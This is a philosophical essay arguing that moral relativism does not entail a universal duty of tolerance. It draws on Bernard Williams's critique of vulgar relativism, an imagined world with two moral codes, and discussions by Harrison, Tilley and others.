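# Why moral relativism does not entail a universal duty of tolerance

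## What do "relativism", "tolerance" and "entail" mean here?

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the moral code of some person or group, usually a society. It belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Many people conclude that if right and wrong depend on a society's code, no society may condemn another or interfere with its practices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), most philosophers think this does not follow. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who named this reasoning "vulgar relativism", argued that it contradicts itself.

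People use "relativism" for at least three claims, so someone with good evidence for one can easily think they have shown another.

### Three claims about polygamy

Some societies permit polygamy and others condemn it. Call a society that permits it P and a society that forbids it F.

*Descriptive moral relativism* is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. P and F count as evidence for it only if their disagreement is about values. Suppose the people of F condemn polygamy because they believe it makes wives miserable, while the people of P permit it because they believe it makes wives secure. Then both societies care about the welfare of wives but disagree about how polygamy affects it, which is a question of fact. Steven Lukes, in his half of Lukes and Runciman's *Relativism* (1974), therefore limits the thesis to conflicts that nobody can settle by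 reducing them to a factual dispute or by bringing one moral principle under another.

*Metaethical moral relativism* concerns truth and justification. On this view, "Polygamy is morally wrong" is true relative to F's code and false relative to P's, and there is no further question of whether it is simply true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* compares this to the weather. Two people in different places can both be right when one says that it is raining and the other says that it is not. Some relativists speak of justification instead of truth. They mean that the two societies have different standards for what counts as a justification, and that reason gives no way of choosing between the standards. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that P and F have different evidence. In this report, "relativism" without an adjective means metaethical moral relativism.

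The claim that moral truth is relative does not follow from the descriptive claim that people's moral views differ. People also hold diverse views about how human beings came to exist, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and one of those accounts may still be correct. Moral objectivists similarly hold that some moral judgments are true non-relatively, meaning true whatever moral code one holds, and that people can know they are true.

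An objectivist can judge polygamy differently in different places. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might hold that polygamy is right in P, where it has good consequences, and wrong in F, where it has bad ones. This view is objectivist rather than relativist because the verdicts differ only with the circumstances, and both are supposed to hold for everyone, including people whose codes reject them.

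The remaining claim, that the people of F ought not to interfere with polygamy in P, is *normative*. Unlike the other two, it is about what people should do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "normative relativism", though it notes that many would classify it as something relativism entails rather than a form of it. The second classification is better here, because including the duty in the definition of relativism would make the entailment trivial.

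Lukes discusses a slightly different normative thesis, that one should judge every act as the actor's own society judges it. He holds that this thesis follows from neither the empirical nor the metaethical claim. It also requires more than tolerance, since a citizen of F who followed it would have to call polygamy in P right, not merely leave it alone.

### Whose code counts

"Relative to a code" does not specify whose code. Suppose a man in P marries a second wife, and a woman in F says he has done wrong.

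According to *agent relativism*, whether a moral judgment is true depends on the code of the person who does the act. The man belongs to P, whose code permits the marriage, so the woman's statement is false. *Appraiser relativism* uses the code of the person who makes the judgment instead. The woman belongs to F, and her statement is true because it agrees with F's code. If the man's neighbour calls the marriage permissible, his statement is also true.

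Appraiser relativism is the more common position among philosophers, but it seems to allow contradictions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons* (2009), a handout on an article by the philosopher David Lyons, gives the example of Alice, who judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara, who judges that it was not. The relativist allows that both judgments may be valid, although they appear to contradict each other. The usual reply is that "wrong" implicitly refers to a moral framework, so Barbara is not denying what Alice asserts. This removes the formal contradiction, though it may not do justice to the way people actually argue about abortion.

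Some theories combine the two forms. Gilbert Harman holds that a judgment about what someone ought to do applies only among people who have an implicit agreement, so the judge and the person judged share a code.

The phrase "it's right for them" fits agent relativism, which is probably where much of the intuitive pull towards tolerance comes from. An appraiser relativist in F has no reason to use the phrase, because by her code what the man in P did was wrong.

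### Tolerance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* describes tolerance as conditional acceptance of, or non-interference with, beliefs and practices that one considers wrong but still "tolerable". An archived version of the entry identifies three components. The first is an objection to the practice. A citizen of F who sees nothing wrong with polygamy is indifferent to it or approves of it, and so does not tolerate it. The second is reasons for accepting the practice, which outweigh the objection without removing it. The third is a limit, reached when the reasons for rejecting the practice become stronger than the reasons for accepting it.

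The University of York's account of toleration adds that the tolerant person must have the power to interfere. If the citizens of F would stop polygamy in P but have no means of doing so, they are resigned to it rather than tolerant of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration lists many reasons for holding back, including respect for autonomy, pacifism, a desire for reciprocity and modesty about one's own ability to judge, all of which an objectivist can accept.

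Tolerance could mean holding back from condemning a practice or from interfering with it. Condemning polygamy in P means judging it wrong and saying so, while interfering means doing something that stops or hinders it, such as passing a law, imposing a sanction or sending troops. A French law in force since 2011, for example, interferes with a practice by banning face veils, which some Muslim women regard as a religious requirement. A French citizen could oppose this interference and still condemn the veil in print as an offence against sexual equality.

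The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism uses "tolerance" to mean only non-interference, and allows a tolerant person to disapprove. The normative relativism described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and also makes it wrong to *judge* another culture. Taken literally, this wider rule does not require tolerance, because tolerance involves restraining an objection, and if the citizens of F may not even think polygamy wrong, they have no objection to restrain. A duty "not to condemn" makes better sense as a duty to keep one's blame to oneself.

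People hope to derive a *universal duty of tolerance* from relativism. This is a duty on everyone, in P, in F and anywhere else, not to interfere with practices that accord with another society's code. Stronger versions also forbid condemning those practices. F's own code might include a rule that its citizens should leave foreigners alone, but that rule would bind only F's citizens and would give no protection against a third society whose code had no such rule.

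### Entailment

A entails B if B cannot be false when A is true. So one consistent case in which relativism is true and there is no universal duty of tolerance is enough to show that relativism does not entail the duty. The case need not be real or likely. For example, moral judgments might be true only relative to codes, and F's code might command its members to suppress polygamy wherever they find it. If that description is consistent, and nothing in it gives everyone a duty of tolerance, then relativism does not entail such a duty.

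Examples of tolerant relativist societies do not have the same force, because a hundred of them would be compatible with another that was not tolerant at all.

Showing that relativism does not entail a duty of tolerance does not show that tolerance is bad or that relativism counts against it. Relativism could still be one premise among several in an argument for tolerance. If the duty follows only after someone adds a moral principle, then relativism entails it only together with that principle.

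### Where the hope of a link came from

In modern times the idea owes much to anthropology. Most Europeans had taken the superiority of their own values for granted, and early anthropologists did too. Franz Boas, the most influential challenger of this assumption in the United States, made it a rule of method to understand a society in its own terms. Anthropologists who follow this rule don't pass moral judgment on the people they study, at least while doing science. The rule is for researchers at work and doesn't settle what anyone else should do.

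Boas's students Ruth Benedict, Melville Herskovits and Margaret Mead went further and defended moral relativism. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures. Herskovits wrote that in practice "the philosophy of relativism is a philosophy of tolerance". By "in practice" he may have meant either that relativists ought to be tolerant or that they tend to be.

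In *Patterns of Culture*, Benedict (1934) responded to people who found only despair in the relativity of cultures. She ended the book with the hope that mankind's "equally valid patterns of life" would give people "new bases for tolerance". "Equally valid" may mean that nobody can show one pattern to be better than another by a standard outside both. It may also express approval of all the patterns, and only that approval seems like a reason to leave them alone.

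A few pages earlier, Benedict also argued for tolerance of misfits within a society. She thought that the American fear of being different was driving people into mental institutions, and she observed that cultures that allow more deviation cannot be shown to suffer for it. This argument depends on suffering being bad, so an objectivist could accept all of it. Her relativism also did not keep her from making harsh judgments. In the same chapter she wrote that, to a modern observer, the disturbed people of Puritan New England were its ministers, not the women they put to death as witches.

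Edvard Westermarck, a social scientist who also wrote moral philosophy, was more guarded. In a passage of *Ethical Relativity* (1932) quoted in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* (Ressler 2008), he answered the charge that it is dangerous to deny that morality is objective. He suspected that moral theory influences practice less than moral theorists like to think. If it has any influence, he wrote, people who learned that there is no absolute standard "would perhaps" become more tolerant, and also more critical in their judgments. W. T. Stace soon objected that such tolerance would extend to atrocities. But Ressler notes that the rest of Westermarck's paragraph is about the critical attitude, not tolerance. Westermarck expected people who traced their moral notions to their origins to find that many came from ignorance and superstition. He also insisted that he judged the conduct of others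 from his own point of view, not theirs, which places him among the appraiser relativists.

Westermarck's remark is a prediction about how people would behave if they came to believe relativism, whereas an entailment concerns what must be the case if relativism is true. Either can hold without the other. News of a neighbour's illness may make a man gentler with him, though the diagnosis does not logically entail a duty to be gentle. A doctrine may also entail something that none of its adherents ever notices, in which case the entailment does not change their conduct. Westermarck could have been wrong about relativism and still right about the effects of believing it, since a false belief can also make people milder.

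Surveys give his prediction some support. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) found that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant, and Wright and colleagues (2008 and 2014) found that people tend to be less tolerant when they regard a moral issue as objective. These correlations don't show whether a duty of tolerance follows from relativism.

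## What is Williams's argument against vulgar relativism?

Williams published his argument in *Interlude* (1972), a six-page chapter of his introductory book *Morality*. He begins by calling relativism "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy", but his target is narrower than that remark suggests. It is relativism in its "vulgar and unregenerate form", which consists of three propositions:

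1. "Right" means, and can only coherently mean, "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" has a functionalist sense.
3. Therefore people in one society do wrong if they condemn another society's values or interfere with them.

The first proposition, the relativist premise, is about the meaning of the word "right", so it goes further than some relativists would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relativists may offer their view as the best explanation of what people already believe, or as something people ought to accept whatever they believe now. A relativist of the second kind could admit that most people use "right" in a non-relative sense and say that they are mistaken.

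Functionalists in social science explain a practice by how it helps keep a society going. In this sense, human sacrifice is right for a society if it helps that society hold together. According to Pomona College's course notes on the chapter, a relativist might want this premise because anyone who makes moral standards relative to a society has to say which standards belong to it. Functionalists answer that these are the standards that maintain the society over generations.

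The third proposition ("the ban" for short) is the stronger version of the universal duty of tolerance, because it forbids condemnation as well as interference.

According to Williams, this view was popular with some liberal colonialists, especially British administrators in places such as West Africa where white men held no land. He allows that the view, though muddled, may have done some good there. He names no philosopher who held all three propositions, and Miranda Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, describes vulgar relativism as a view he "invents for the purpose" of his objection. The argument therefore matters only to the extent that people reason this way. Herskovits came close to doing so when he called relativism a philosophy of tolerance, and the inference is still popular outside philosophy.

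### From "right for the Ashanti" to "right"

Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti, a people of what is now Ghana. The vulgar relativist moves through four statements:

- Human sacrifice was right for the Ashanti.
- Human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti.
- Human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right.
- We had no business to interfere with it.

At the start, "for the Ashanti" makes the rightness relative to a society. "Among the Ashanti" might still do that, or it might only indicate where the sacrifices took place. Once the phrase has moved next to "human sacrifice", it only identifies which sacrifices are meant, and "right" is no longer relative to any society. It would be a similar mistake to infer from chocolate being poisonous for dogs that the chocolate in a dog's bowl is simply poisonous, so that nobody should eat it.

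Dropping the qualification matters because only the unqualified "right" gives the British a reason to stay away. If human sacrifice helped to hold Ashanti society together, that is a fact about the Ashanti, and the British still have to decide what to do about it.

The vulgar relativist can now read the ban in two ways. If it is non-relative, it contradicts the premise from which it is supposed to follow:

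1. If the relativist premise is true, "wrong" can only mean "wrong for" some society.
2. The ban calls condemnation and interference "wrong".
3. So the ban can only mean that they are wrong for some society.
4. But the vulgar relativist intends the ban to hold for every society, whatever happens to be right for that society.
5. So the vulgar relativist uses "wrong" in a sense that the premise rules out.

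Nobody can consistently assert both the premise and the ban. If the non-relative sense of "wrong" is coherent, the premise is false, and if it isn't, the ban has no meaning in the sense the relativist intends.

Suppose instead that the ban on interference is relative. Williams writes that the theory then allows us to say, at most, that it was right for *our* society, in the sense of functionally valuable for it, not to interfere with the Ashanti. He objects that the relativist meant more than this. Someone who says that the British had no business in Ashanti affairs would not withdraw the remark on learning that interference helped British society function.

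Williams also thinks it "very dubiously true" that non-interference was valuable for our society. He gives no reasons, but one reason for doubt is that Britain fought several wars against the Ashanti in the nineteenth century and then annexed their kingdom, and British society survived.

Williams does not consider making the ban relative to the Ashanti. On this reading the ban is probably true, since British non-interference was surely valuable for Ashanti society. But then British interference is wrong for the Ashanti, and the relativist premise gives no way to infer that it is wrong for the British, so a colonial officer still would not know what he ought to do.

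Agent relativism, which fits the phrase "it's right for them," does not establish a universal duty of tolerance either. It judges an act by the code of the person who performs it, so the Ashanti code determines whether the sacrifice is wrong, but the British code determines whether the British interference is wrong.

### What counts as a society

A relativist who dropped the functionalist second proposition and measured right and wrong by a society's moral code would still contradict himself if he added a non-relative ban. The relative reading of the ban would become more plausible, because the code of a modern liberal society may well require its members to leave other societies alone, but that requirement would bind only its members. Bennigson (1999), in *The Truth in Vulgar Relativism*, is among those who have taken up the vulgar relativist's case.

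Williams attacks functionalism separately, mainly because it is difficult to say what "a society" is. If we define a society partly by its values, it cannot survive losing them, because whatever came afterwards would be a different society. The claim that Ashanti society needed human sacrifice to survive would then be a tautology, which we could know without studying the Ashanti.

If a society's survival instead means that its people survive and have descendants, the statement is a factual claim, but claims of this kind are often false. Williams's example is the Welsh nationalists who speak of the Welsh language as a condition of the survival of Welsh society. They sometimes give the impression that Welsh people would die if they forgot the language. The Ashanti likewise survived the end of human sacrifice.

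The functionalist's argument can look strong if the meaning of "survive" changes halfway through. The claim that a society must keep its values to survive is certain only in the first sense of the word, but a society's survival seems a matter of life and death only in the second sense.

Williams grants that a practice may be connected to the rest of a society in more ways than an outsider can see, so that discouraging it changes much more than anyone expected. People who lose certain institutions may survive physically but in a "deracinated and hopeless condition". He thinks these empirical claims would be of the first importance to anyone deciding what to do, but they "cannot take over the work of deciding". A district officer who learned that a ritual held a community together would have a strong reason to leave it alone, but he would also have to consider what the ritual did to its victims.

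A functionalist might try to avoid this by treating the second proposition as a test of rightness, so that a practice is right wherever it sustains the society that has it. "Human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right" would then follow without any trick of wording, provided that the sacrifices did sustain Ashanti society. But the test would hold for everyone, like the consequentialist's principle about polygamy, so anyone relying on it would no longer be a relativist. The ban on interference would not follow either, because interference can itself be a practice that sustains a society, and the test would make an empire's conquests right if it lived by them.

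Societies are hardest to identify where people most need guidance. One of Williams's cases is the government of Ghana, which had to decide how to deal with what remained of traditional Ashanti society. He chose it to avoid the extra complications of colonialism. Suppose that a traditional institution holds the Ashanti together but makes Ghana harder to govern as one country. It is then right for Ashanti society and wrong for Ghanaian society, and the Ashanti belong to both. If the Ashanti are a separate society, the ban on interfering with other societies requires the government to keep out. If they are part of Ghanaian society, the ban does not apply. Before the government could use the ban, it would have to settle how far the Ashanti should remain separate, which was the main thing it had to decide. Williams remarks that modern African nationalists might well deplore the "tribalist and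 conservative implications" of vulgar relativism.

Williams gives two further cases. The first is other societies' confrontation with Nazi Germany. Pomona College's notes point out that the two sides in a war are not a single society, so no standards could serve to maintain them as one, and the functionalist seems to be left with no moral standards for war. The second is the position of black people in the United States, where a major issue was whether to regard them as a society with its own future or to relate their values and future to those of a larger group. Studying what keeps "the society" going cannot settle that, because one would first have to assume which group is the society.

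Even where the boundaries are clear, the members of a society may not share its supposed values. Fricker discusses the story that medieval samurai tested their swords on random passers-by. Relativists have used such stories to suggest that what was right for a samurai differs from what is right for us. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams replied that this assumes that people in medieval Japan generally approved of the practice, which the passers-by presumably did not. Inferring a society's morality from what its warriors did unpunished favors the warriors' view over their victims'. The same doubt applies to "right among the Ashanti", if it means that the Ashanti thought the sacrifices right, because it doesn't specify which Ashanti thought so or whether they included the victims.

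### Disagreement about how to treat other moralities

Williams argues that vulgar relativists mistakenly try to "conjure" a non-relative principle about how societies should treat one another out of the fact that societies have different values. Societies can also disagree about how to treat other moralities. One may hold that foreigners should be left to their own customs, another that it has a duty to convert them, and another that foreign customs are none of its concern unless they threaten trade. A relativist who takes moral disagreement seriously has no reason to treat this subject as an exception. Ressler, building on an earlier argument by Geoffrey Harrison, concludes more generally that relativism and tolerance have no necessary relation.

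An objectivist can accept that societies disagree about morality and also believe in a universal duty of tolerance, but she cannot derive the duty from the disagreement alone. People who start from descriptive relativism therefore have a bad argument for a conclusion that may still be true. Only those who start from the relativist claim about the meaning of "right" contradict themselves, because that claim is inconsistent with a universal duty.

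Williams then argues that it is hard to regard any morality as applying only to one group. Every morality contains some element of universalization, in that it applies its judgments to everyone of a certain kind. In a tribal morality this may mean only members of the tribe, but he thinks it gradually extends to persons as such. A morality also works by giving people strong reactions, which "cannot merely evaporate" when those people meet others from elsewhere. He considers "when in Rome do as the Romans do" at best a principle of etiquette.

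These remarks are less conclusive than the charge of contradiction. Williams speaks only of features that "tend to make it difficult" to confine a morality to a group, and his example of tribal morality shows that people have done so. The remarks do count against the idea that people who took their own morality to be local would naturally become tolerant, since someone brought up to be horrified by the killing of captives is still horrified when the killers were brought up differently.

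People do revise such reactions, and Williams thinks they are often right to. With wider experience, a traveller may stop regarding some issue as a moral matter, or may find that a practice which looked like something he deplored at home is very different. Williams imagines missionaries who saw the husbands in a polygamous society as "seedy bigamists", though he doubts there were any. They would have been wrong about what they saw, since a bigamist at home deceives his wives and breaks the law. But insisting that a traveller must always adapt in this way, even to practices he finds inhuman, requires a particular moral view, which Williams thinks is implausible. Pomona College's notes add that if all judgment across cultures were out of place, it would be hard to see how people could learn from other cultures, as anthropologists surely think they can.

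### Cortez's men and the burglar

Williams writes that "Every society has its own standards" may be a useful maxim for studying societies, but that it is a painless one, because people who study a society seldom have to act. He therefore considers the Spanish soldiers in Mexico, who did. Bernal Díaz, who went there with Cortez, described their horror when they came upon the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed human beings. The soldiers had few moral pretensions, and Williams thinks it absurd to call their reaction merely parochial or self-righteous. He says it indicated that they regarded the Indians "as men rather than as wild animals", although their conduct did not always indicate this.

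According to Pomona College's notes, the case shows how hard it is to stop judging other people by one's own standards. That is part of Williams's point, but difficulty alone is no objection to a ban on such judgments, since many duties are hard to fulfil. His remark about men and animals provides a stronger objection. The soldiers' horror depended on seeing both the priests and the victims as human beings, since nobody is morally horrified when a jaguar kills a deer. To train themselves out of that horror in the name of tolerance, the soldiers would have had to treat the Aztecs as less like themselves.

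The case is a stronger objection to the ban on condemnation than to the ban on interference. The soldiers could be right to be horrified without being right to do anything about it, still less to conquer Mexico. The obvious reply is that they should not have been there at all. Williams answers "perhaps", but points out that this reply is itself a non-relative moral judgment, so a vulgar relativist is not entitled to it. It also leaves open what the soldiers should have done once they were there. Williams asks whether a burglar who breaks into a house and finds the householder about to kill someone is bound, as a trespasser, to stand back.

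Presumably he is not. A person with no right to be somewhere may still be free to stop a crime there, and perhaps have a duty to. The example therefore refutes the assumption, which people often rely on when they object to Cortez, that anyone who is wrong to be somewhere must also be wrong to interfere there. It does not test whether one society may impose its standards on another, because the burglar and the householder live under the same law and probably agree that murder is wrong. The burglar also stops a killing without taking over the house, whereas Cortez took over the country.

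A reader could accept Williams's whole argument and still oppose every colonial intervention in history, on the ground that each did more harm than good or violated the rights of the people it was supposed to help. Williams himself says it is obvious that many people have interfered with other societies when they should not have, that they have interfered without understanding, and that they have often used more brutality than they were trying to stop. He denies only that the nature of morality itself could make it wrong for any society ever to interfere with another, or could require a rational person to accept foreign practices.

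### Whether the charge refutes relativism

Williams later argued that we cannot properly appraise a way of life that is no real option for us, such as that of a medieval samurai. A critic might suspect that his objection to vulgar relativism applies to any view that restricts judgment between societies, including this one. According to Edward (2026), in *Bernard Williams secondary literature summaries*, the philosopher Jack Meiland's "Bernard Williams' Relativism" (*Mind*, 1979) explains how Williams's later view avoids the inconsistency. The view contains absolute standards for whether a person can genuinely appraise another society's practices, so the limit on judgment is not itself relative to a society.

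Meiland then asks how such a view is still relativist. He answers that whether a practice can be appraised depends on who is appraising it, since a way of life may be a genuine option for one person and not for another. He also doubts that appraisal is limited in this way. An ethical businessman and a Marxist could both regard the samurai as a parasite who contributed nothing to his society's economy, though neither could become a samurai.

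Meiland's explanation suggests a way out for the vulgar relativist, who might also make one standard absolute by saying that all moral truths are relative except the duty of tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this position and replies that its defenders would have to show that it is not merely ad hoc. The position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". It also gives up the inference from relativism to tolerance, because if tolerance is an exception to relativism, the relativity of all other moral truths cannot be what makes it a duty.

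Harman's relativism restricts moral judgment without any such exception, limiting the moral "ought" to people who share certain reasons for acting. In Fricker's account, Harman concludes that we can say the Holocaust ought not to have happened, but cannot direct the moral "ought" at Hitler himself. Fricker finds it absurd to put Hitler beyond moral judgment. The view does not contradict itself, however, because Harman says that such a judgment has a condition Hitler does not meet, not that it is morally *wrong* to judge him. No duty to leave Hitler alone follows, so Harman's relativism does not support the ban.

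So the charge of inconsistency refutes relativism combined with a non-relative ban, but not relativism without the ban. Fricker compares the charge to Plato's attack on Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things, but the two cases differ. If every truth is relative, then so is the truth of that statement, and the problem arises before Protagoras has drawn any moral conclusion. By contrast, the claim that "right" means "right for a given society" is about the meaning of a word. It makes no moral demand on anyone, so a relativist can hold that it is true for everybody without using "right" in a non-relative sense.

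Williams's closing paragraph limits the charge of inconsistency to the step from relativism to non-interference, although his opening insult suggests that he thought he had refuted more than that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists his book as a criticism of "some versions" of metaethical and normative relativism. His remarks about universalization raise some difficulty for relativism itself, but he does not present them as a disproof.

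The contradiction also does not determine which of the two claims a vulgar relativist should abandon. Someone who is more certain that interference is wrong than that "right" is relative should keep the ban on interference and become an objectivist, at least about tolerance, while someone more certain of the relativity should give up the ban.

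## Why does relativism leave tolerance undecided?

Williams's charge of contradiction applies to people who hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and who also say that interference is wrong in a non-relative sense. A relativist could escape the charge by making a weaker claim about the meaning of "right" or about tolerance. A more general argument, using only a definition of relativism and one imaginary world, covers these relativists too.

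### A world with two codes

Suppose a moral judgment is true relative to a society if and only if it is one of the principles of that society's code or follows from them. Imagine a world with two societies, A and B. The people of A practise human sacrifice, which their code permits. Their code also includes the duty of tolerance, which requires everyone to leave alone any practice that accords with another society's code. B's code includes no such duty, and it requires B's members to suppress human sacrifice wherever they find it.

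Relativism holds without exception in this world, because the truth of every moral judgment depends on a code. "Everyone has a duty of tolerance" is true relative to A's code but false relative to B's, because B's code requires its members to do something that the duty forbids.

If we now remove the duty of tolerance from A's code and change nothing else, relativism still holds, but the duty is no longer true relative to any society. So relativism does not entail that the duty is true non-relatively, relative to every code, or even relative to at least one code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that relativism by itself does not entail that "people ought to be tolerant" is true in any society, and that the statement may be false in some. The same argument works for relativists who speak of justification instead of truth, and for those who think each person has their own code,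 in which case A and B can be two people.

The codes could also agree on tolerance. If B's code dropped its order to suppress sacrifice and both codes included the duty of tolerance, that duty would be true relative to every society. That world is also consistent, so relativism does not rule out the duty either. In *Relativism, Absolutism, and Tolerance*, Kim and Wreen (2003) likewise find relativism and tolerance compatible but deny that either follows from the other. They say the same of tolerance and the view that only one moral code is true.

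A relativist can still have a reason to be tolerant. According to teaching material from Queensborough Community College, relativists have just as much reason for intolerance as for tolerance. That would be true of someone with no moral code. But a member of A whose code includes the duty of tolerance has a reason to be tolerant, though that reason doesn't apply to members of B.

The "if and only if" in the definition may look like a weak point. Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, criticises philosophers who argue that relativism does not entail tolerance because, for a relativist, an act is right if and only if it is customary in the agent's society, which makes intolerance right wherever it is customary. Tilley agrees with their conclusion but thinks they are unfair to relativists, who need only hold that an act is right *only if* it is customary. Being a bachelor is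 relative to marital status in this weaker way, since only unmarried people are bachelors but not all unmarried people are. The weaker formula also avoids the absurd result that we could discover what is right by taking a poll.

The example of A and B survives this criticism. B's code does not contain the duty of tolerance, so the "only if" half of the definition is enough to show that the duty is not true relative to B. The "if" half matters only for the further claim that B's members really ought to suppress the sacrifices. Tilley does not mention that his own formula has a worse consequence for tolerance. If an act is right only if it is customary, and the people of B do not customarily leave human sacrifice alone, then it is not right for them to leave it alone.

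A relativist might instead deny that B's code is a moral code, perhaps by arguing that a genuine morality must promote peace between societies. Tolerance might then follow, but it would follow from that requirement, which is not part of relativism.

### One act under three readings

The example leaves open whose code applies when members of the two societies meet. Suppose A's code again contains the duty of tolerance, and a man from B travels to A, comes across a sacrifice and stops it by force.

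| Whose code decides | Code applied | Verdict on the interference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | B's | Right, and required |
| The appraiser's, if she belongs to A | A's | Wrong |
| The appraiser's, if she belongs to B | B's | Right, and required |
| That of the place where the act occurs | A's | Wrong |

An agent relativist has to judge the man from B by B's code, just as she had to judge the British by theirs, so she must call his interference right. Under agent relativism, the people of A are mistaken when they say that he did wrong, because they are judging him by A's code and only B's code applies to his conduct. Bennigson tries to derive tolerance from agent relativism by adding principles about when people may interfere with one another, but relativism is then no longer the only premise.

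For an appraiser relativist, a woman in A who condemns the interference and a woman in B who praises it are both saying something true. The woman in A might still condemn it if A's code had no duty of tolerance, since A could have a separate rule against disturbing sacred rites. Either way, her judgment is true relative to a code that the man from B does not hold.

Judging the act by the code of the place seems to protect A better, because visitors must answer to local standards, but it covers only what people do in A. If the government of B stays at home and refuses to trade with A until the sacrifices end, its officials are acting in B, and by B's code they are right. The same reading can also require intolerance. If a society's code required everyone present to help persecute a minority, a visitor would have to help.

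### Harrison's observer

Many people will still feel that relativism must have some bearing on tolerance. They may think that if no moral code is privileged, nobody is in a position to decide between codes, so nobody should interfere with others. Geoffrey Harrison discussed this thought in "Relativism and Tolerance" (1976), which Ressler considers the clearest analysis of the question.

Harrison considers a doctor who must decide whether to give a child a blood transfusion when the parents reject transfusions on religious grounds. The doctor might say that the decision belongs to the parents, but he still has to choose between giving the transfusion and letting their wishes prevail, and the child could die as a result. Harrison concludes that the question of who is to decide is part of the question of what one should do. The doctor needs a moral reason to defer to the parents, just as he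 needs one to give the transfusion.

Harrison then distinguishes observers of moral systems from participants in them. Relativism is a theory about moral systems, and an observer can ask whether it is true without using any of them. Anyone who advocates or practises tolerance, however, is taking part in a particular morality. So a person who makes a moral claim for or against tolerance is speaking as a participant, not as a relativist.

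A linguist is in a similar position. She may report that a double negative is correct in one dialect and a mistake in another, and that dialects are correct only relative to the habits of some group of speakers. But she still has to speak in some dialect, and her theory doesn't determine which one. Likewise, when a relativist stops describing moralities and meets the man from B, she has to respond to him somehow, and she will do so by her own standards.

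According to Harrison, people connect relativism with tolerance because the claim that one moral system is "as good as" another is ambiguous. It can mean that the systems are equal in formal or logical respects, for example that each is consistent or that neither follows from the facts alone. An observer can establish this kind of equality, but it creates no obligation. Two codes may be equally consistent even if one requires its adherents to destroy the other. The claim can also be a moral one, that the systems deserve equal approval, and a duty to leave them alone then seems to follow.

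But the moral reading is not part of relativism, and Harrison thinks it is hard to maintain. Anyone who adopts a morality must reject at least part of any morality incompatible with it. Someone who believes that killing captives is wrong cannot also think that a code requiring it is morally as good as her own. Likewise, someone whose morality includes tolerance has to reject whatever in another code demands intolerance.

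### "Impose" and "no right to interfere"

Tilley finds a similar ambiguity in a popular argument that relativism requires tolerance. Its proponents reason that if relativism is true, we can't impose our morality on people of other cultures, so we must refrain from imposing it, and that restraint is tolerance.

Tilley distinguishes three things "imposing our morality" might mean. It might mean confidently saying that foreigners share one of our obligations. It might mean forcing them to comply with a demand simply because we are subject to it. Or it might mean making them victims of our morality, which happens when our moral views lead us to harm the innocent. In Tilley's view, people do this to animals when they kill them for food because they believe it is permissible.

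His main example is the Crimean Tatars of the seventeenth century, who raided Russians and Cossacks every year and sold their captives as slaves throughout the Ottoman Empire. They thought this was permissible, and some of them no doubt thought it was their duty. If the Tatars had become relativists, they would have granted that "We are obliged to raid and enslave people" was true of Tatars but false of Russians. They would have stopped thinking that Russians shared their obligation, but this would have given them no reason to stop enslaving Russians.

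The popular argument therefore moves from a limit on what we can truthfully say about foreigners to a limit on what we may do to them. Tilley mentions in passing that even the step from "can't" to "must refrain" is invalid. A statement is not wrong to make merely because it is untrue. The opening premise also holds only because Tilley defines relativism by the agent's culture. An appraiser relativist can say that the Russians share her obligation and be right by her own code.

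"No one has a right to interfere" is also ambiguous. Ressler reports that Michael Wreen identified an equivocation in this phrase in 2001, and that the existence of several moral truths makes it harder to keep the meanings apart. In ordinary speech, the phrase usually expresses a prohibition. If a neighbour has no right to read someone's letters, he must not read them. But it can also mean only that no one has a particular entitlement. Nobody has a right to the last free seat on a train, yet whoever reaches it first may sit down.

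Relativism supports the claim about interference only in this weaker sense. If there are no non-relative rights, B has no non-relative right to interfere in A, but A also has no non-relative right to be left alone, and B has no non-relative duty to leave it alone. Reading "no right to interfere" as a prohibition requires keeping that non-relative duty after giving up the non-relative right.

### Mussolini's inference

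Some relativists have drawn the opposite conclusion. Tilley ends his essay with a passage from Benito Mussolini's *Diuturna*, which he found quoted in H. B. Veatch's *Rational Man* (1962). Mussolini writes that there is "nothing more relativistic than Fascist attitudes and activity". He says the modern relativist infers from the equal value of all ideologies that everybody has a right to create his own and to try to enforce it with all the energy he has.

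Tilley quotes the passage to cast doubt on the psychological claim that people who believe in relativism will almost surely take a "hands off" approach to other cultures. He does not claim that Mussolini held exactly the cultural relativism that Tilley discusses. One man is little evidence against the psychological claim, and Mussolini may have wanted power first and found the philosophy afterwards. Tilley also wrote that he knew of no thorough research on the claim. Later surveys have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant, though Mussolini could be an exception.

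Mussolini inferred a universal licence to interfere from the equality of codes, and his inference fails logically in the same way as the liberal administrators' inference to a universal ban on interference. If every code contained the duty of tolerance, relativism would still be true, but no code would give anyone the right to enforce an ideology on another society. If Mussolini meant that everybody has this right independently of any code, he was asserting the kind of moral truth that relativism excludes.

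Graham (1996), in *Tolerance, Pluralism, and Relativism*, attributes to Mussolini, or to the Fascist philosopher Giovanni Gentile, the belief that war, rather than truth or reason, decides between cultures. Graham says only that this belief is consistent with cultural relativism, which is enough for his argument. Someone can think that no culture is truer than another and still find some admirable and others contemptible. In his example, Slav culture might appear contemptible only to people of an "Aryan" culture, but they would still see it that way and might act on it. Relativism would count against their contempt only if they had claimed that it was correct in a non-relative sense.

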